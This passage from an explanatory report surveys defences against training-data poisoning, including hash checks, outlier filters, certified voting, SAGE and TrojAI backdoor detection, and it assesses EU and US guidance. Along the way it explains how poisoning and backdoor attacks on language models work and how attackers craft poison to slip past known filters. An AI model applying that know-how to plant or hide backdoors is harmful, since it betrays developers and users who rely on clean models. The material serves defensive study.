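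But there would also be no reports if nobody had succeeded, so their absence can't support a claim that hidden attacks are common. Searching the data directly, as Carlini and colleagues did with two public image datasets, is more informative, but outsiders can't do this for the most widely used language models because the companies behind them don't publish their training sets.

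## Which defences work, and at what cost?

A developer can defend against poisoning while collecting data, filtering it, training the model, or inspecting the finished model. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences similarly, by whether they come before, during or after training. Acting early is usually cheaper, because a developer who finds poison in a finished model may have to retrain it.

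### Checks at collection

Checking each downloaded image against its published hash stops split-view poisoning completely, but it also rejects many harmless images. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of CC-3M with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. The check would reject the other 1.8 million (62% of those still online), most of which had probably changed because a site had resized or re-encoded them.

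A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more images. But an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider it a real defence. Publishing hashes also achieves little if nobody checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub both came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. A hash also can't help if the image was already poisoned when the maintainers listed it.

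For Wikipedia, the aim is to make an attacker's edit stay up longer before it can enter a snapshot. If the snapshot program copied articles in random order over T hours, and editors took an average of Δ hours to undo a bad edit, the share of articles protected would be roughly

1 − Δ/T

With Δ at 2.5 hours and T at 24, that is about 90%. The remaining 10% is more than the 6.5% that Carlini and colleagues estimated for the existing system, but their estimate deliberately assumed that the attacker would time edits badly, so randomising would help more than this comparison suggests. It would help less if the attacker kept restoring the edit from new accounts.

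Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors made in the meantime. Editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the wait would cut the number that get through to a fifth. A day's delay matters very little when snapshots come out twice a month. Neither measure helps much with articles that few people watch, or with edits that look correct to a human editor.

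Developers can also keep records of where their data came from. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends a signed log that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. If the log fails a check before training, the developer should stop and audit the dataset. The check exposes tampering with data the developer already holds, but it can't show whether the data was already poisoned when it was collected. If a developer later learns that a site published poisoned data, they can use the log to find what else came from that site.

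General web crawls are the hardest to defend. Carlini and colleagues point out that there is no trusted original to compare a page with, no editor reviews it, and honest pages can change completely. They suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, which the NSA also recommends. This would stop an attacker who controls a single domain, but it would also discard anything that only one honest site has published. An attacker with enough sites, such as the Pravda network with its more than 190, could still fake the agreement.

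### Filtering out unusual data

Ordinary curation isn't designed to detect attacks. It removed most of the comments that Graf and colleagues planted, but mainly because of the pages the comments appeared on. A security filter has to detect the poison itself, and the simplest approach is to remove outliers.

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) analyses several filters for training data. A norm filter limits how far an example can be from zero, whatever its label. A centroid filter limits its distance from the average of its own class. A slab filter measures that distance only along the line between the two class averages.

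Suppose the positive class is centred on (3, 0), the negative class is centred on (−3, 0), and every clean example lies within a distance of 1 from the centre of its class. The table gives the tightest limits that keep all the clean examples.

| Planted example, labeled positive | Norm filter, limit 4 | Centroid filter, limit 1 | Slab filter, limit 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (−3, 0) | Accepts (3) | Rejects (6) | Rejects (36) |
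| (3, 5) | Rejects (5.8) | Rejects (5) | Accepts (0) |
| (2.2, 0) | Accepts (2.2) | Accepts (0.8) | Accepts (4.8) |

The norm filter accepts an example from the exact centre of the wrong class, so it is nearly useless against false labels. All three defences accept the last example, which shifts the decision boundary only slightly.

In 2017, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang worked out how much damage can get past a filter. Let f be the classifier that results from training on the filtered data, and suppose the poison equals a fraction ε of the clean data. For any other classifier g of the same type,

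clean loss of f ≤ clean loss of g + ε × (largest loss of g on any item the filter accepts)

where the clean losses are averages. This holds because f has the lowest total loss on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, so its total can't exceed that of g. Its clean loss is at most its total, since losses are never negative. And no planted item can cost g more than the worst item that gets through the filter.

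Suppose g has an average clean loss of 0.10, the poison equals 3% of the clean data, and g's loss on any accepted item is at most 2. The clean loss of f is then at most 0.10 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.16. If the filter accepts items on which g's loss is as high as 20, the limit rises to 0.70. The bound is approximate because it assumes the training set is large enough to represent new data and the filter doesn't remove many important clean items.

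Steinhardt and colleagues found that classifiers trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, or dogs from fish, resisted attack when defended by a simple filter. Despite the filter, 3% poisoned data could raise the error rate of a film-review classifier from 12% to 23%.

A year later, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang broke a wider range of filters. They placed poisoned examples close together so that none looked like an outlier. They also wrote the filter's rules into the attacker's optimisation as constraints, which lets an attacker who knows the filter search for the most harmful data it accepts. Poisoning 3% of the data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%.

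Wang and colleagues studied a model that updates after every new example, as a malware detector might. They proved that an attacker who can insert examples anywhere in the stream always defeats a norm filter quickly. To bring the model within a distance ε of one the attacker has chosen, it is enough to plant about

C log(λ/ε)

examples, where λ is the size of the chosen model's parameter vector. Because of the logarithm, getting ten times closer takes the same number of extra examples each time. A tighter limit raises C, but it also rejects honest data. The centroid and slab filters can make some targets unreachable, however many examples the attacker plants. Wang and colleagues found the slab filter the most promising overall, and all the filters worked better when the classes were far apart. But they assumed that the defender had set the centroid and slab filters using clean data that the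 attacker couldn't touch.

The assumption that a developer has a clean set of data is hard to meet. Suppose 1% of a training set is poisoned, and a developer has people check 100 images from it. If they miss 86% of the poisoned images, as inspectors did in the test that *SAGE* describes, there is a 58% chance that at least one stays in the "clean" set. A single poisoned image was enough to make a detector that relies on a clean set of 100 images do worse than guessing.

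SAGE uses the poison that inspectors do find. It trains a network on a separate collection of images to place similar images close together. It then compares each suspect image with a small set that experts have verified as clean or poisoned, and computes

poison score = Σ gⱼ exp(τsⱼ) / Σ exp(τsⱼ)

where sⱼ is the similarity to verified image j, and gⱼ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to a known poison and of 0.6 and 0.5 to two clean images. Its score is 0.94 if τ is 10, but only 0.41 if τ is 1.

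On CIFAR-10, the SAGE defence found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks without a trigger, and those attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. It discarded less than 2% of the training data, so it lost fewer than 520 clean images. It also suppressed clean-label backdoors. The only other defence that suppressed them significantly better discarded so much data that the classifier's accuracy fell below 50%.

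SAGE can't help a developer who has never found any poison. The tests also used small images and hundreds of poison samples, so they don't show whether a handful of known examples would be enough to find the rest in a web crawl. But the method suits a company that has just discovered an attack and wants to know how much of its data was poisoned.

### A guarantee from voting

A certificate is a proof that a prediction can't change if the attacker alters at most a stated number of training items. Levine and Feizi published a simple way to get one in 2021. The developer splits the training set into slices, trains a separate model on each, and takes a vote among their predictions. The developer assigns each item to a slice by a fixed rule based on the item's own content, so adding an item doesn't move any others, and each poison sample can affect only one model.

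Suppose 1,000 models classify a photo. Of these, 620 vote for "dog", 330 for "cat" and 50 for other classes. In the worst case, each poison sample turns one vote for "dog" into a vote for "cat", which narrows the lead by two. The lead is 290, so it takes 145 poison samples to produce a tie at 475 each. With 144 or fewer, the answer stays "dog" no matter what the samples contain. The same is true of 145 if the rule for ties favours "dog". (Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because the new version may go into a different slice.)

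The guarantee also covers backdoors because it applies to any input the models vote on, including one with a trigger. It proves only that the poison didn't change the answer, so "dog" could still be wrong.

The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. The table shows the trade-off for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The last column gives the best case, in which all the models agree.

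| Slices | Images per model | Poison samples that can't change the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5,000 | 4 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 24 |
| 250 | 200 | 124 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 499 |

With 1,000 slices, each model trains on about five images of each class. Voting cancels out some of the models' individual mistakes, but it can't make up for what none of them has learned. Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of their test predictions against more than 500 added images for handwritten digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples, but against only nine for CIFAR-10.

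Training separate models on slices of the data doesn't carry over to large language models, which are useful because they learn from an enormous amount of text. The largest model in the 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. If that data were split into 1,000 slices, each would contain 260 million tokens, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough for a model with 13 million parameters. A thousand models that small, even combined, wouldn't match one large model. The developer could instead train 1,000 full-sized models on the slices with about as much compute as the original run, but each would see far too little text, and all 1,000 would have to answer every question.

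Voting is also harder with text. Two models rarely write the same paragraph, so the developer would have to hold a vote on every token. Many continuations can be reasonable, and the lead is often small. The leading token would have to be more than 500 votes ahead to withstand 250 poisoned documents.

The NSA recommends combining several models because poison may affect only some of them. This works only if the models learn from different data, since models trained on the same web crawl could all learn the same backdoor.

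### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

Many organisations use models trained by someone else and can't see the training data. The US intelligence research programme TrojAI (final report by Reese and colleagues) therefore concentrated on inspecting finished models and left the search for poisoned training data to others. It began in 2020 and tested two main ways to detect a backdoor.

Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical oddities that may indicate a backdoor. It is fast because it doesn't require running the model. It worked best on small models when researchers had other models to compare them with. In large models, the backdoor's effect on the parameters was too small to stand out.

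Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour. For each class c, the defender searches for the smallest change t that makes the model assign c to many different inputs. A typical version minimises

Σ ℓ(f(x + t), c) + λ · size(t)

over a set of clean inputs x. Suppose it takes a patch of about 100 pixels to push most images into each of nine classes, but only four pixels to push them into the tenth. The four-pixel patch is probably a planted trigger, or close to one. According to Reese and colleagues, this was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew, but it requires a lot of computation.

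Neither method solves the problem for large language models, where Reese and colleagues call it a security crisis. A trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, and testing one every microsecond would take around 10 billion years. A guided search can skip most of these possibilities, but only if it has some signal to follow. The trigger could also be an idea or a turn in the conversation, with no fixed wording. The defender also has to guess the planted behaviour, whereas with an image classifier there is a short list of classes to try.

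Detectors also rarely transferred between domains. One that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting it took significant work. Models develop "natural trojans" even without an attacker, by learning shortcuts from their training data. For example, a classifier that has only seen cows on grass may respond to the grass. A detector can flag such a shortcut as a planted trigger, so a detection doesn't prove sabotage. The shortcut is still worth fixing, because an attacker could exploit it.

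Ordinary capability tests can't replace these methods, because the test questions almost never contain the trigger. A developer who relied on general benchmarks would have released the poisoned agents described in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

A developer who finds a backdoor may be unable to remove it. Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance as an unsolved scientific problem. Existing repairs can weaken a backdoor, but the defender can't be sure that nothing is left. In post-training experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, clean training almost eliminated a backdoor, but a little more poison easily brought it back.

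The dependable remedy is to remove the poisoned data and train the model again. This requires having the data and knowing which part to remove. A company that downloaded the model may have neither, in which case it would have to replace the model or restrict what it can do. For this reason, Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, including dedicated teams that attack a model before release, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring while it is in use.

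### Does moving second help the defender?

Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect the dataset and the trained model. This was part of its case for publishing the 250-document result, which might otherwise mainly have helped attackers.

The argument is strongest for data that a developer has kept. An attacker who planted poison in 2024 can't change that stored copy to evade a detector from 2026. Once investigators know a trigger, they can easily search a whole archive for it, and a method like SAGE can look for similar items that don't match exactly.

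But someone first has to find a poisoned document. In the largest training set that Souly and colleagues used, 250 poisoned documents are about one in 620,000, if clean documents are the same average length as poisoned ones. A person reading one document a minute would take roughly five working years to reach the first. Checking a random sample of 10,000 documents gives a 1.6% chance of finding any poisoned ones.

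A filter can still work without identifying each poisoned document, though, if the developer is willing to lose some clean ones. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents. It would remove about 1.5 million clean documents from the same training set and leave 25 poisoned ones. The attack would probably fail, since even 100 poisoned documents were too few in the experiment, and losing 1% of the clean text would hardly affect the model. This makes pretraining data easier to defend than a recommender system, where wrongly deleting accounts angers real customers.

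To get 250 documents past that filter, the attacker would need to plant 2,500. That is an obstacle for someone posting comments, but not for someone who owns a large website. The attacker could also rewrite the documents to evade the filter. If the filter is public, the attacker can test drafts against it before posting, and the defender loses the advantage of moving second. The attacker can't do this with a private filter or one developed after the documents are posted.

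No one has shown that a filter this good exists for poisoned text in general. One may be feasible for gibberish, which doesn't look like normal writing. A well-written false claim is much harder to separate from honest text, and removing everything that resembles it could remove one side of a genuine disagreement.

Attackers and defenders take repeated turns, because developers collect new data for each model and an attacker who sees one attempt fail can change the next. If the defender discovers poison only after release, the model may already have caused harm. Moving second therefore helps defenders investigate and repair an attack much more than it helps them prevent a new one. Anthropic calls for defences that work at scale even when the number of poison samples stays constant.

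### Legal duties and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct legal duties, but they don't apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems and were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In a 2026 amendment, the EU delayed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

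*Article 10 Data and data governance* requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their training data, including its collection and origin, in a way that suits its purpose. Paragraph 3 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. A careful provider would probably catch crude label flipping while meeting these requirements. But a clean-label poison image has no visible error, and a few hundred planted documents hardly affect whether a dataset is representative.

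According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance, and requires technical measures to address data and model poisoning where appropriate. These measures must suit the risks and circumstances. The article doesn't specify how many poison samples a system should withstand or which test would prove it, so much will depend on the missing standards.

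The amendment also created a shortcut for high-risk systems that fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products. These systems will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they satisfy certain conditions in that law. It is not yet clear whether assessors who follow this route will look closely at training data.

These duties don't apply to several kinds of system. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Spam filters and shopping recommenders generally aren't high-risk, and general-purpose language models have separate rules. Companies that supply models or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give its provider the information and technical access it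 needs. The Act exempts suppliers of free open-source tools and components from this requirement, unless they supply a general-purpose model. If that exemption covers public datasets, the requirement doesn't address a common source of poisoned data.

In the United States, the official documents are voluntary. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives developers and regulators common names for attacks and describes possible defences, but it doesn't set a standard that systems must meet. The NSA published its guidance in May 2025 with the support of agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK. In the announcement *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, only "encouraged" organisations such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

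Much of the NSA guidance is sound, including its advice on hashes, signatures and records of origin. It describes filtering web-scale data as "a best-effort endeavor" and advises organisations that can't check web-crawled datasets properly not to use them. For a small company that wants to train a language model, this could mean giving up most of the available text.

Two of NSA's recommendations are weaker. NSA suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poison when there is only a little of it. This can work against general damage, which depends on the poison rate. But five months later, Souly and colleagues reported that 100 times as much clean fine-tuning data hardly changed the number of poison samples needed for a backdoor. NSA also advises operators to treat gradual changes in a system's performance as probable drift in its input data, and abrupt changes as a probable attack. But a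 backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger, and a planted preference may never cause an abrupt one.

The NSA also advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certification that a dataset or model is free from *known* compromised data. Without evidence of how the provider checked, the certification gives a buyer little protection, because a provider who never looked for poison could sign it truthfully.
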